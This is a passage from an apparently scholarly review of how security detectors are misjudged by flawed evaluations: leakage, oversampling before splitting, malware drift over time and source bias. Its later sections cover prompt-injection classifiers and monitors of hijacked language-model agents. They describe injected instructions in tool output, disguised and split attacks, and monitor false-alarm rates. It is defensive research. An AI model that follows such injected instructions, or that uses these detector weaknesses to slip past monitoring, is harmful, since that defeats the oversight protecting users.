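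Choosing settings or thresholds by their test scores can inflate the reported accuracy. Suppose ten versions of a detector each have a true accuracy of 90%, and luck in the test moves each score by about one percentage point. If the luck is independent, the best of the ten will score about 91.5% on average, and the extra 1.5 points will be due to luck. In Roth's data, the gain from picking the best seed disappeared by about 5,000 items, where luck has less influence.

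Thresholds have the same problem, and it can be severe at low false-positive rates. Suppose a developer has 1,000 benign test items and sets the threshold just above the second-highest benign score. Only one benign item gets flagged, so the measured FPR is 0.1%. But a new benign item is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 possible ranks among them, and it will exceed the threshold if it ranks first or second. The expected FPR is therefore 2 in 1,001, or about 0.2%, twice the measured figure. On the example network, that would mean about 2,000 false alarms a day instead of 1,000.

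The remedy is to choose settings and thresholds within the training folds, either on a validation set held back from them or by a second cross-validation inside them. The test fold is then used only to score the final choice. Using a second cross-validation in this way is also called nested cross-validation, although its purpose is to choose fairly, not to calculate an interval.

When positives are rare, researchers often add more of them to the training data, either by copying existing ones or by using SMOTE, which creates artificial positives by blending a real one with a similar one. If they do this before splitting the data, copies or blends of a test item can end up in the training folds.

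Suppose a dataset has 50 malicious files, and a researcher adds two copies of each, making 150, before shuffling everything into five folds. A malicious file in the test fold has no identical file in training only if both of its copies landed in the same fold, and the chance of that is about 1/5 × 1/5, or 4%. So about 144 of the 150 files have a copy in training. If the model detects every file it was trained on but only 40% of new ones, it will catch all 144 plus two or three of the other six, and its measured recall will be about 98%. If the researcher had split first and copied only the training files, measured recall would have been about 40%. Using more folds inflates recall further, because with ten folds about 99% of the files would have a copy in training.

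*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) describes a reanalysis of more than 20 studies that predicted premature birth with near-perfect scores. Those scores collapsed when the researchers split the data before oversampling. The survey also examined 71 papers proposing new oversampling methods. Of these, 34 stated that they had resampled only the training data, 36 didn't say, and one reported numbers implying that it had oversampled the whole dataset.

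*The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), an audit of a dataset about telephone customers, compared SMOTE with class weighting, which makes errors on the rare class count for more but adds no items. When both were applied in the same faulty order, only SMOTE inflated the results. *Improving IoT Intrusion Detection Through SMOTE-Based Oversampling and Extended Multi-Model Evaluation* (2026) followed the correct order, expanding the training set from 51,720 to 335,517 items and leaving the test set unchanged.

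**Near-duplicates and related records.** Data can also contain duplicates from the start, such as slightly altered versions of one malicious program or related records from one attack campaign. Shuffling them into random folds has the same effect as copying files before the split. When Roth planted duplicates, flexible models that can memorise individual items, such as decision trees, gained more from them than simple models did.

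Arp and colleagues tested programs that identify who wrote a piece of code, using 1,632 files written by 204 people for a programming competition. Most competitors had pasted their own template into each of their files, often without using it. When the researchers removed unused code from the test files, the accuracy of two leading methods fell by 48%. After retraining without the unused code, the methods were 6% and 7% below their original accuracy.

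Researchers usually handle related records with grouped folds. They assign each record to a group, such as an attack campaign or a malware family, and put whole groups into folds, so no group appears in both the training and test sets. Grouping by author wouldn't have worked for the code authors, because a program can't learn to recognise someone whose files are all in the test set. The researchers in that case had to remove the shared material itself.

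Grouped folds estimate how well a detector handles new campaigns, while random folds estimate how well it handles more records from campaigns it has already seen. Grouped folds will therefore understate the performance of a detector that mostly faces known malware families, and random folds will overstate how well a detector catches new attacks.

Grouping records by campaign can also show that a dataset contains few independent attacks. Suppose 10,000 attack records come from 20 campaigns, one with 9,050 records and 19 with 50 each. A detector that catches every record of the large campaign and nothing else has a TPR of 90.5% per record but detects only one of the 20 campaigns. Researchers who use grouped folds should therefore report results by campaign as well as by record.

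### How common are these faults?

Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers published over about ten years at the four leading security conferences. Two reviewers checked each paper for ten faults and gave its authors the benefit of the doubt. They found at least three faults in every paper, with unrepresentative data in 90% of papers and leakage in 73%. The papers discussed only 22% of the problems. Arp and colleagues also surveyed the papers' 135 authors. The 49 who replied agreed with the findings about their own papers 63% of the time on average. Arp and colleagues chose the papers to represent a range of topics, so the percentages are not precise estimates for the whole field. They also don't measure how much each fault changed the results.

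A later review, *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025), examined 72 security papers that use or test large language models, published in 2023 and 2024 at leading security and software engineering conferences. Every paper had at least one of nine faults. Leakage was present or likely in 47 papers (65%). In 27 of those it was only likely, usually because the test data had been public before the model's training ended.

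Cross-validation can't prevent this kind of leakage, even if a researcher splits the dataset carefully, because the language model may have read all of it during its original training. To test how much this could matter, Evertz and colleagues added test data to the training set of a model that finds vulnerable code. Adding 20% of the test data raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11 on three datasets.

Evertz and colleagues then looked for real leakage in seven existing models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. They gave each model the first half of each of 100 code functions and 100 developers' notes from a well-known vulnerability dataset, and asked it to complete them. No model reproduced any of them. They consider this strong evidence that the models had not trained on the dataset, but it is weaker than that, because a model might benefit from training on an example it cannot reproduce. Their preferred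 safeguard is to use only test data created after the model's training ended, which avoids the question.

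## Why do random folds flatter a detector when attacks change over time?

Testing only on data newer than the training data is a good safeguard for malware detectors as well as language models. Most malware belongs to a family, a group of programs that share code because the same people wrote them or others copied them. A detector trained on some members of a family can often recognise the rest. Random folds scatter each family across the training and test sets, so the detector is usually tested on relatives of its training files. In use, it also faces new families that appear after training ends, and it has not trained on any of their members.

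Suppose a detector catches 95% of malware from families it trained on and 40% of malware from new ones. Testing with random folds will give a TPR close to 95%. Once half of the malware comes from new families, the TPR falls to 67.5%, although the detector hasn't changed.

Malware families can come and go quickly. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) covers 858,859 Android apps from 2013 to 2025, except 2015, for which its source had too few apps. The Dowgin family made up 32% of the malware in 2014 and only 0.2% in 2017. Another, Dnotua, grew from two apps in 2013 to 18% of the malware in 2017. Benign apps change too, as Android and the tools for writing apps develop. In this dataset, the features of benign apps moved further from those of 2013 than malware's did, so an ageing detector may raise more false alarms as well as miss more attacks.

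Grouped folds solve only part of this problem, because the model can still train on software written years after the files it is tested on.

### Separating time from the class ratio

Kan and colleagues use "temporal bias" for tests that give the model knowledge from the future or otherwise mix up the dates of training and test items, and "spatial bias" for an unrealistic share of malware in the data. They measured both using 259,230 Android apps from January 2014 to December 2018, about 10% of them malicious. The labels came from VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus programs. An app counted as benign if no program flagged it and as malicious if at least four did. The researchers left out apps flagged by one to three programs, which made up about 9% of the collection they drew on and are probably among the hardest to classify.

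They tested two detectors that use the same features, such as the permissions an app requests and the system functions it calls. Drebin is a linear classifier, and DeepDrebin is a neural network. In the time-ordered test, both were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the following four years. The table shows their F1 scores when malware made up 90% or 10% of both the training and test sets. The last row gives the chance baseline, which is the F1 score from flagging every app as malware.

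| Test | Drebin, 90% malware | Drebin, 10% malware | DeepDrebin, 90% malware | DeepDrebin, 10% malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Training before testing | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Flagging everything | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.18 |

Drebin's F1 falls from 0.98 in the most flattering test to 0.47 in the most realistic one. Changing the class ratio first lowers it by 0.13, to 0.85, and putting the data in time order then lowers it by another 0.38. In the opposite order, time order lowers it by 0.18 and the class ratio by 0.33. There is no single correct way to divide the loss, because much of the decay doesn't show up in F1 when nearly everything is malware. In the time-ordered tests with 90% malware, both detectors have respectable scores, but flagging everything would score higher. The comparison at 10% is more useful because the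 researchers consider that ratio realistic, and there the change to time order causes most of the loss.

Using a realistic share of malware in the test set alone would not reveal the problem. When Drebin was trained on 2014 data that was 10% malware, raising the share of malware in the later test set from 10% to 90% increased its F1 only from 0.47 to 0.53. The detector missed about two-thirds of the malware, which keeps F1 low even with perfect precision.

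DeepDrebin's F1 of 0.36 may partly reflect an unlucky training run, since its error counts for the same years elsewhere in the study imply an F1 of about 0.45. Drebin's F1 also fell, from 0.91 to 0.58, in the first version of the study, from 2019, which Kan and colleagues later extended. That version used 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, again with 10% malware, so the fall is not peculiar to this dataset's size or dates.

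### Three rules for a realistic test

The extended study sets three constraints:

1. Every training item must be older than every test item.
2. Within each test period, malicious and benign items must come from the same dates. The same should hold for the training data.
3. The share of malware in the test set must be close to the share in the field.

Breaking the second rule can let a model separate the classes without learning anything about malware. Suppose a researcher takes malware from an archive of 2014 apps and benign apps from a store in 2017. The model can then tell them apart by looking for system functions that Android introduced in 2016. Breaking this rule doesn't always raise the score, though. At 10% malware, using different periods for the two classes raised Drebin's F1 from 0.58 to 0.77 in the 2019 version but lowered it from 0.47 to 0.30 in the extended one. The size and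 direction of the error depend on which dates the researcher combines.

For the third rule, Kan and colleagues chose 10% malware. This was within the 6% to 16.3% range of estimates they had gathered for Android, and it gave them enough malware to analyse in each month. The estimates are shares of apps in stores and collections, so they don't measure how often a phone's owner installs malware. At Drebin's error rates over the four test years, precision would range from about 56% if 6% of apps were malicious to about 80% if 16.3% were.

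The training set doesn't have to follow the third rule. The share of malware in a test set represents the share in the real world, so changing it means measuring how the detector performs under different conditions. Developers can choose the share in the training set, much as they choose a threshold. Training on a larger share of malware tends to make a model flag more apps, which raises recall and lowers precision.

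Kan and colleagues chose the training ratio without using the test data. They held back the last four months of the training year as a validation set with a realistic share of malware. They discarded different numbers of benign apps from the earlier months, trained a model on each mix, and kept the ratio that gave the best F1 within a limit on total errors. For Drebin, this was 55% malware. Over the four test years, the change reduced missed malicious apps from 13,251 to 10,409 but raised false positives from 3,201 to 12,053, and F1 barely improved. That trade-off might suit an app store where a tenth of submissions are malicious, but on a network where attacks are much rarer, nearly four times as many false positives would not be worth the extra detections.

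### Measuring performance over time

A detector that starts well and fades needs more than one score. Kan and colleagues divide the test data into N equal periods, such as months, and calculate a measure P, such as F1, separately for each. They then summarise the curve by the area under it, which they call the area under time (AUT):

AUT = 1 / (N − 1) × sum from k = 1 to N − 1 of (P(k) + P(k + 1)) / 2

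Here P(k) is the score in period k. For three months with F1 scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, the AUT is (0.7 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.6. The AUT is an average in which the first and last periods count half as much as the others. A detector with perfect scores throughout has an AUT of 1.

Over 48 months, Drebin had an AUT of 0.50 and DeepDrebin 0.49. Yearly figures show when the losses occurred.

| Test year | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
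|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 2016 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 2017 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 2018 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

For the first two years, recall fell while precision held steady, as one would expect if the detectors were missing new malware. Precision dropped after that.

Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026), in *EXE-Bench*, object that the AUT ignores how many items each period contains. They weight each F1 by the period's share of the test items. If a detector has an F1 of 0.9 in a month with 100 files and 0.3 in a month with 900, the AUT is 0.6 but the weighted average is 0.36. The weighted average is better if the monthly counts match the detector's future workload. Equal weights are easier to defend in research datasets, where the counts often depend on when somebody collected the files. Either way, the counts should appear next to the scores, because an F1 from a month with very few malicious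 files is mostly noise.

### What newer data show

Apps from 2014 to 2018 are now old, and both Android and attackers' methods have changed since then. More recent collections show the same problem over longer periods, but some of their numbers reflect other changes as well as decay.

Kamol and colleagues trained several kinds of model on apps from 2013 and tested them on later years. The table shows the average results for LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, trained on features like Drebin's.

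| Test years | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 2016–2017 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| 2018–2025 | 0.36 | 0.84 |

The share of malware in this dataset was 40% in 2013, 62% in 2020 and 1.3% in 2025. In the last two years, F1 would have been low even for a detector that hadn't aged. But the share can't explain the collapse in 2016 and 2017, when it was 44% and 29%, close to the 32% of 2014. Flagging everything in those two years would have given an average F1 of about 0.53, higher than the trained model's.

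The AUROC, which doesn't depend on the class ratio, supports this reading. It fell substantially, so the model had become worse at ranking malware above benign apps. But it stayed well above 0.5, so the ranking was still much better than chance, and part of the fall in F1 probably came from a threshold that no longer suited the scores. The AUROC was slightly higher for 2018–2025 than for 2016–2017. Performance doesn't have to get worse every year, because old malware families can return and some years' malware is easier to detect.

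Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied a harder task in *AndroTruth*, naming the family a malicious app belongs to. They took the family names of 8,172 apps from experts' written analyses, because antivirus programs often disagree about names. The apps date from 2016 to 2025 and come from 187 families. In five-fold cross-validation, two classifiers, AndMFC and Meta-MAMC, were both about 97% accurate. The researchers had removed families with fewer than five members and stratified the folds, so every family in the test set was also in training.

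They then trained the classifiers on all apps from before a given year and tested them on later apps from the same families.

| Start of test period | Training apps | AndMFC accuracy | Meta-MAMC accuracy | Later apps from families absent in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4,451 | 10% | 8% | 79% |
| 2021 | 5,090 | 16% | 11% | 29% |
| 2022 | 5,728 | 26% | 33% | 23% |

The last column, calculated from the numbers of test apps, shows that most of the malware that appeared from 2020 onwards belonged to families that a classifier trained on earlier apps couldn't have named. Random folds can conceal this problem. The accuracy figures exclude those apps, so they show that known families had changed too. Smaller training sets are unlikely to be the main reason for the lower accuracy, since five-fold cross-validation trains on only about 6,500 apps. These results don't show how many of the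 apps a malware detector would have missed, because a program can misname a family and still recognise that an app is malicious.

The problem extends beyond Android. Some malware contacts its operators through constantly changing web addresses that an algorithm generates. *DRIFT* (2026) trained three detectors of such addresses on one year and tested them on later years, up to 2025. Each dataset had 1.5 million benign and 1.5 million malicious addresses, so the class ratio couldn't affect the comparison. The share of malicious addresses that the detectors missed rose sharply as the gap between the training and test years grew.

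Data can also change when nobody is trying to evade the classifier. *SEROA* (2026) examined programs that identify which online service produced a stretch of encrypted traffic, a task related to website fingerprinting. With random splits, three existing methods had an average F1 across services above 0.90. When the test traffic was newer than the training traffic, the average fell to about 0.75. A website fingerprinting attack could lose accuracy in the same way when the monitored pages are redesigned.

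### Where is the decay weaker?

Results for Windows programs and PDF files are less alarming. Kan and colleagues trained a detector on Windows programs from the first three months of 2017 and tested it on the next 21 months, for an AUT of 0.80. Performance dropped mainly from January 2018, and part of the drop may have occurred because the dataset's creators deliberately included more elusive malware from that year. A PDF detector trained on four weeks of files from 2012 had an AUT of 0.97 over the following ten weeks. PDF is a stable format, which may have helped, but ten weeks is also a short time for attacks to change.

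*AsmRAG* (Karbab, 2026) trained a standard Windows detector on files first seen before June 2022 and tested it on files first seen a year or more later, where it still had an F1 of 0.93. However, all the malware came from 17 families, so the test included few of the new families that make time-ordered tests difficult. The result shows that a detector can keep recognising old families for at least a year, which is useful when those families are still common.

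Ponte and colleagues found much larger losses on Windows. They trained 30 detectors on a random split of files from 2017 or earlier, then tested them on files dated from January 2019 to April 2022. The best detector's F1 fell from 0.99 on the random split to 0.78 on the later files. MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, also started at 0.99 but fell to 0.52. A buyer who saw only the random-split results would have considered the two equally good. The later files came from a different collection, so time may not be the only cause, but the results still make it hard to assume that Windows is an exception.

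### How much does retraining restore?

Detectors can be retrained as new apps appear. Kan and colleagues did this each month, adding the new apps to the training data. When they labeled only some of the apps, they chose the ones the model was least certain about. The table gives the AUT for F1 over 48 months.

| Apps labeled over four years | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.49 |
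| 1,993 (1% a month) | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 10,052 (5% a month) | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 50,355 (25% a month) | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| 201,490 (all) | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Labeling just 1% of the apps gave nearly half of the improvement that labeling all of them did. Expert labels are expensive, and Kan and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company could check only 80 files a day by hand. At that rate, labeling the 1% (1,993 apps) would take 25 days, while labeling all 201,490 would take almost seven years, longer than the test period.

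With full monthly retraining, the results come close to the cross-validated F1 scores of 0.85 and 0.84. On this dataset, cross-validation gave a fair estimate of how well a detector performs if someone retrains it every month with a correct label for every new app. Few organisations could do that. Automatic labels from antivirus programs take less work but may arrive late. The 2019 version of the study cites evidence that they take about a year to become stable.

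Longer tests suggest that updating also has limits. Kamol and colleagues tested a method that uses 400 new labels a month. Its score with Drebin-like features was 0.96 in 2014, 0.87 in 2016–2017 and 0.71 from 2018 to 2025. A second method's score, with the same number of labels, fell from 0.92 to 0.21. In *MARD* (2026), a regularly updated Android detector kept an F1 of about 0.90 from 2017 to 2019 but dropped to 0.71 in 2021. *MARD* argues that updating can't fully solve the problem if the list of features stays the same. For instance, a model can't learn from a new system function if its features don't record whether an app uses it.

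An alternative is to quarantine apps unlike those in the training data instead of classifying them. When Kan and colleagues did this, DeepDrebin's AUT rose from 0.49 to 0.61 without new labels, but over four years the method quarantined 35,127 apps that someone would have to examine or leave blocked.

### One history is a small sample

A time-ordered test avoids the inflated accuracy of random folds, but it gives a noisier estimate. Researchers can reshuffle random folds and average the results, but they have only one record of how malware changed in 2017. A large dataset doesn't remove this uncertainty, because thousands of test files may come from a few campaigns, with the detector catching or missing all the files in a campaign together.

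Drebin's average F1 was 0.55 in months 43 to 45 of the test and 0.14 in the next three months, so testing on only one of those quarters would have led to a very different conclusion from testing on only the other. The ranking of detectors can also change with the length of the test. In the 2019 version, with two years of test data, deep learning appeared to resist decay better than the older methods. In the extended study, DeepDrebin was again ahead after two years, with an AUT of 0.64 to Drebin's 0.61, but after four years the two were level.

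One large family can have a similar effect. Bai and colleagues tested Meta-MAMC twice on 1,861 apps from 2022 onwards, using different training sets. Its accuracy was 76% in one test and 33% in the other, but its average F1 across families was about 0.20 both times. The difference in accuracy therefore probably came from a few large families, such as Godfather, a banking trojan that makes up 14% of the whole dataset.

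Time-ordered tests also need reliable dates. Le points out that most security benchmarks lack usable ones, and that a dataset collected at a single moment can't reveal drift however a researcher splits it. Ponte and colleagues relied on timestamps inside Windows programs and discarded the implausible ones, but malware authors can forge these timestamps. First-submission dates from VirusTotal were no better, since 45% of the files they checked were first submitted after the dataset's creators had collected them.

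Researchers can reduce the noise by repeating the test from several starting points, as *DRIFT* does by training on different years. They should report the separate results as well as the average, to show how much the choice of year matters. However, the repetitions are few and not independent. Each starting point needs one year for training and at least one for testing, so five years of data provide only four starting points, and all four tests include the final year.

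## Why do random splits flatter a detector trained on a few data sources?

Random folds mix sources as well as dates, so every source appears in both the training and test sets. Researchers often take malicious and benign items from different sources, and each source leaves traces in its items, such as a file format, a writing style or a range of network addresses. If a source supplies only one class, a detector can learn to predict the label from those traces, and random folds hide this problem because the same traces also predict the label in the test set.

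Arp and colleagues demonstrated this with AndroZoo, a collection of more than 11 million Android apps from 18 sources, including Google Play and several Chinese stores. About 80% of the apps come from Google Play, but among those that at least ten antivirus programs flag, about 70% come from Chinese stores. A researcher who draws benign and malicious apps at random will therefore get benign apps mostly from Google Play and malicious apps mostly from Chinese stores.

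To measure the effect, they built two datasets with the same 10,000 benign apps from Google Play. They added 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese stores to one dataset and 1,000 from Google Play to the other. They then trained a linear classifier on each, once with Drebin's features and once with those of another detector, OPSEQS.

| Measure | Drebin, Chinese malware | Drebin, Google Play malware | OPSEQS, Chinese malware | OPSEQS, Google Play malware |
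|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.994 | 0.980 | 0.972 | 0.948 |
| Precision | 0.968 | 0.930 | 0.822 | 0.713 |
| Recall | 0.964 | 0.846 | 0.883 | 0.734 |

Drebin's accuracy fell by only 1.4 percentage points because ten in every eleven apps are benign. Scaled to the full 11,000 apps, its errors more than tripled, from about 68 to about 218. Missed malware rose from about 36 apps to 154, and false positives rose from about 32 to 64 even though the benign apps were the same.

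Recall may have fallen partly because malware on Google Play, which has got past Google's checks, is harder to detect than malware from other stores. But the model did use the store as a clue. The address play.google.com was among the five features that counted most strongly towards calling an app benign, although it has nothing to do with whether an app is harmful.

Arp and colleagues note that a correlation like this can mislead in one setting and be a valid signal in another. A scanner for phones whose owners use both kinds of store could reasonably treat an app's origin as evidence, but origin is no help in scanning new submissions to Google Play, because they all have the same one.

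### Leaving out a whole dataset

Leave-one-dataset-out testing exposes a detector's reliance on its data sources. It is grouped cross-validation in which each fold is a whole dataset, so each test uses a dataset the model did not train on.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, applied it to classifiers that screen prompts sent to language models. The malicious prompts included jailbreaks, which try to talk a model out of its safety rules, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in material the model reads, such as an email. Fomin combined 18 public datasets, for a total of about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. For each prompt, Fomin recorded a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading, and trained a logistic regression on these activations to classify the prompts.

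| Language model | AUROC, five-fold cross-validation | AUROC, leaving out whole datasets | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

When AUC falls from 0.996 to 0.912, ranking errors become 22 times as frequent. The detector scores a benign prompt above a malicious one in 0.4% of pairs with random folds and in 8.8% with whole datasets left out.

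The loss varied greatly between datasets. One dataset contains only benign emails from the energy company Enron. The Llama-based classifier flagged 0.8% of the test emails when other Enron emails were in the training data, and 17.4% when they weren't. The two figures come from different samples of the emails, but sampling is unlikely to explain such a large difference. On another dataset, SafeGuard, accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. The loss also depended on the language model. When InjecAgent was left out of training, the Llama-based classifier detected 98.9% of that dataset's attacks and the one based on Qwen-3.5-2B detected none. Developers therefore can't correct a cross-validated score by subtracting a standard amount.

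Fomin also tested how well a classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from. It was right for 96.6% of prompts when it used features extracted from Llama's activations, and for 89.1% when it used the activations themselves, as the main classifier did. Always guessing the largest dataset would have been right for about 14%.

Eleven of the datasets contained only one class, so recognising one of them was enough to determine the label. Five datasets with a real mixture of classes still had an average gap of 12.5 points, so the single-class datasets don't fully explain the gap. Recognising a mixed dataset also helps a model, since each has its own base rate and typical attacks.

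It is harder to show that these shortcuts cause the gap. In one version of the classifier, 14 of the 50 features with the most weight lost more than half their weight when a particular dataset was left out, which suggests that each was useful mainly for that dataset. Yet deleting them hardly changed the AUROC, because other features compensated. Removing the 16 activation patterns that best identified the datasets lowered accuracy on new datasets by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random patterns had almost no effect. The signs of an attack seem to overlap with the signs of a dataset, so a developer can't simply remove the latter. None of the seven remedies Fomin tried improved accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

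The pooled AUROC may exaggerate the loss somewhat. A dataset with only one class has no AUROC, so Fomin ranked the scores from all the held-out datasets together. Those scores came from different models, and Forman and Scholz showed that pooling such scores can lower the AUROC. Within single datasets containing both classes, where no pooling was needed, the AUROC ranged from 0.655 to 0.994, so some of the individual losses were real and large.

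Intrusion detection has a longer history of such failures. *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that random forests were 95.08% accurate on UNSW-NB15 and 99.79% accurate on another public dataset, TON IoT. When trained on either dataset and tested on the other, they were less than 40% accurate. A poorly placed threshold or a different class ratio could account for part of that fall. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) describes an earlier study in which four classifiers fell from near-perfect accuracy to chance level on variants of their training dataset.

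A detector can miss many attacks even when the test dataset is closely related to the training dataset. Campos trained detectors on CIC-IDS2017 and tested them on CIC-IDS2018, which has the same features and types of attack. XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, had a precision of 0.996 but a recall of only 0.235, so its alarms were almost always right but it missed about three-quarters of the attacks. Random forests did better overall, with a precision of 0.897 and a recall of 0.683.

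### Leaving out types of attack

A single dataset can also, in effect, contain several sources if its creators produced each type of attack differently. Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, generated 5,441 prompts from templates and fine-tuned a small language model to classify them. The classifier was 100% accurate on a random split. Because of the templates, 70.1% of the test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt.

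Akhi then left three types of attack out of training: disguised prompts, such as reversed text or base64; prompts that split an instruction into parts for the model to reassemble; and attacks in other languages. Accuracy fell to 75.5%. Always answering "malicious" would have had an accuracy of 66.0% and an F1 of 79.5%, which is higher than the classifier's F1 of 77.9%.

How far accuracy falls depends on how many unfamiliar attacks the test contains. Here, the three missing types made up 40% of all test prompts. In a repeat of the experiment, the classifier caught every attack of the types it had trained on, but 88.1% of the split instructions and only 18.2% of the disguised prompts. The same classifier would have scored much higher on a test set with fewer disguised prompts.

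Akhi next added 24 examples of disguised and split attacks to the training data. On a test restricted to those two missing types and the benign prompts, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. This gain doesn't show that a few examples solve the problem, because the results were different on new prompts that Akhi wrote in unfamiliar codes and formats, half of them harmless.

| Prompts in disguised form | Correct without the 24 examples | Correct with them |
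|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 23.3% | 96.0% |
| Harmless | 92.0% | 9.3% |

The training data contained no harmless prompts in these forms, so the classifier learned to treat the form itself as an attack. This is a smaller version of the Android problem, in which all the examples from one source belonged to one class. A test set without harmless disguised prompts would have shown only the improvement.

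Published detectors had similar trouble with prompts from other datasets. A classifier from the company deepset, trained on one part of deepset's public dataset, caught 98.3% of the injections in the test part and flagged none of the legitimate prompts. On Akhi's prompts, it caught every attack but flagged 332 of 418 legitimate prompts, or 79%. Akhi's classifier flagged no legitimate prompts in deepset's test set but caught only 22.2% of the injections.

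### Easy and hard negatives

Hard negatives are harmless items that resemble attacks. An email containing the question "How do I ignore whitespace in Python?" is one, because "ignore" is common in prompt injections. Whoever built the test set usually chose its share of hard negatives, and that share can change the false-positive rate a lot.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured how much this matters. A language-model agent carries out tasks by calling tools, such as an email client or a payment service, and reads what each tool returns. An attacker can hide instructions in that output that redirect the agent. The detectors look for signs of this in a trace, the record of the agent's tool calls during a session.

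In the eleven published evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test sets that contained both classes. None of the evaluations varied that share. The researchers then ran their own tests on AgentDrift, a benchmark of 12,536 artificial sessions. One of their detectors, a logistic regression that used the number of calls to each tool and general features such as session length, had an AUROC of 0.879. With its threshold set to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data, it caught 77.1% of those in the test data.

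At an attack rate of 2%, the formula gives this detector a precision of only 0.076, or about 12 false alarms for each true one. That figure also depends on which negatives the detector is tested on.

| Negatives in the test | FPR | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary benign sessions only | 0.118 | 0.117 |
| The benchmark's mixture, 27% hard negatives | 0.192 | 0.076 |
| Hard negatives only | 0.387 | 0.039 |

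If h is the share of negatives that are hard, the overall rate is:

FPR = h × FPR on hard negatives + (1 − h) × FPR on easy negatives

Precision can thus vary threefold while the detector, its threshold and the base rate all stay the same. Halving the attack rate from 2% to 1% would have a smaller effect. A single FPR is hard to interpret without the value of h. Separate rates for the two kinds of negative are better, because a reader can combine them using a local estimate of h.

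Test designers can include hard negatives without presenting them as typical. NotInject, which *Confidently Wrong* (2026) also covers, is a public set of benign prompts that contain trigger words from injections. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), one test combines attacks with NotInject prompts, and another uses a standard benchmark without deliberate look-alikes. The NotInject test can reveal that a detector reacts to vocabulary, but its false positive rate would poorly predict the rate in an office where few people write such prompts.

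### Near-perfect on one benchmark, useless on another

Abbasi and colleagues also tested whether five kinds of detector trained on AgentDrift work on AgentDojo, a benchmark with recorded runs of real language models. As a control, they trained the same kinds of detector on AgentDojo itself, keeping all runs of a user task in the same fold.

| What the detector uses | AUROC within AgentDrift | Trained on AgentDrift, tested on AgentDojo | AUROC within AgentDojo |
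|---|---|---|---|
| General behaviour | 0.830 | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| General behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| General behaviour and order of tool calls | 0.936 | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Numerical summaries of each step's text | 0.998 | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Frequencies of words and word pairs | 0.999 | 0.520 | 0.996 |

Every result in the middle column is statistically indistinguishable from chance (0.5). The last column shows that at least the stronger detectors can detect AgentDojo's attacks, so their chance-level results are not due to the attacks being undetectable.

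The word-frequency detector shows that a model can score very well on two benchmarks without learning anything that carries over. Each category of session in AgentDrift was generated in a different way, so the wording differs between categories. The token "2026", for example, appears in 74% of benign training sessions and 5% of successful attacks. It wasn't the only clue, since removing all digits changed the AUROC by at most 0.001. In AgentDojo, five fixed phrases appear in 99.6% of the successful attacks and in none of the benign runs. A rule that only searches for those phrases has an AUROC of 0.998.

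The two benchmarks differ in many other ways, including their tools (only 7 of AgentDojo's 67 also occur in AgentDrift), attacks and definitions of a successful hijack. The experiment therefore can't show which difference caused the failure, but it does show that a score of 0.999 within a benchmark is no evidence that a detector will work elsewhere.

One detector, Meta's AlignmentCheck, did perform well outside its training data. It gives a language model the user's request and the agent's actions, and the model judges whether the latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. AlignmentCheck had trained on neither benchmark. It also doesn't read the tools' output, so it can't pick up the wording of the injected text. With the open model Llama 3.3 70B, its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.930. Meta had evaluated the monitor's prompt on that benchmark, so the result may be somewhat optimistic.

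The monitor ranked runs well, but its alarms were still unreliable. With its standard decision rule, it flagged 90.0% of hijacked runs and 17.3% of benign ones, for a precision of 0.096 at a 2% attack rate. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, a commercial model, the AUROC was almost the same (0.934), but the monitor flagged only 3.8% of benign runs and its precision was 0.320. On AgentDrift, however, that version flagged 31.3% of the negatives and its precision fell to 0.054, a larger change than switching models had made.

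### Why do thresholds fail when the ranking survives?

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, but a threshold depends on their values, which can shift on a new source even if the order stays the same.

Logistic regression adds up its weighted features and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Suppose a detector flags every session with a total above 0, which corresponds to a score of 0.5. If three benign sessions have totals of −3, −2 and −1 and an attack has a total of 1, the detector makes no mistakes. On a new source, something unrelated to attacks adds 2.5 to every total, making them −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 3.5. The attack still ranks first, so the AUROC is still 1, but the detector now flags two of the three benign sessions.

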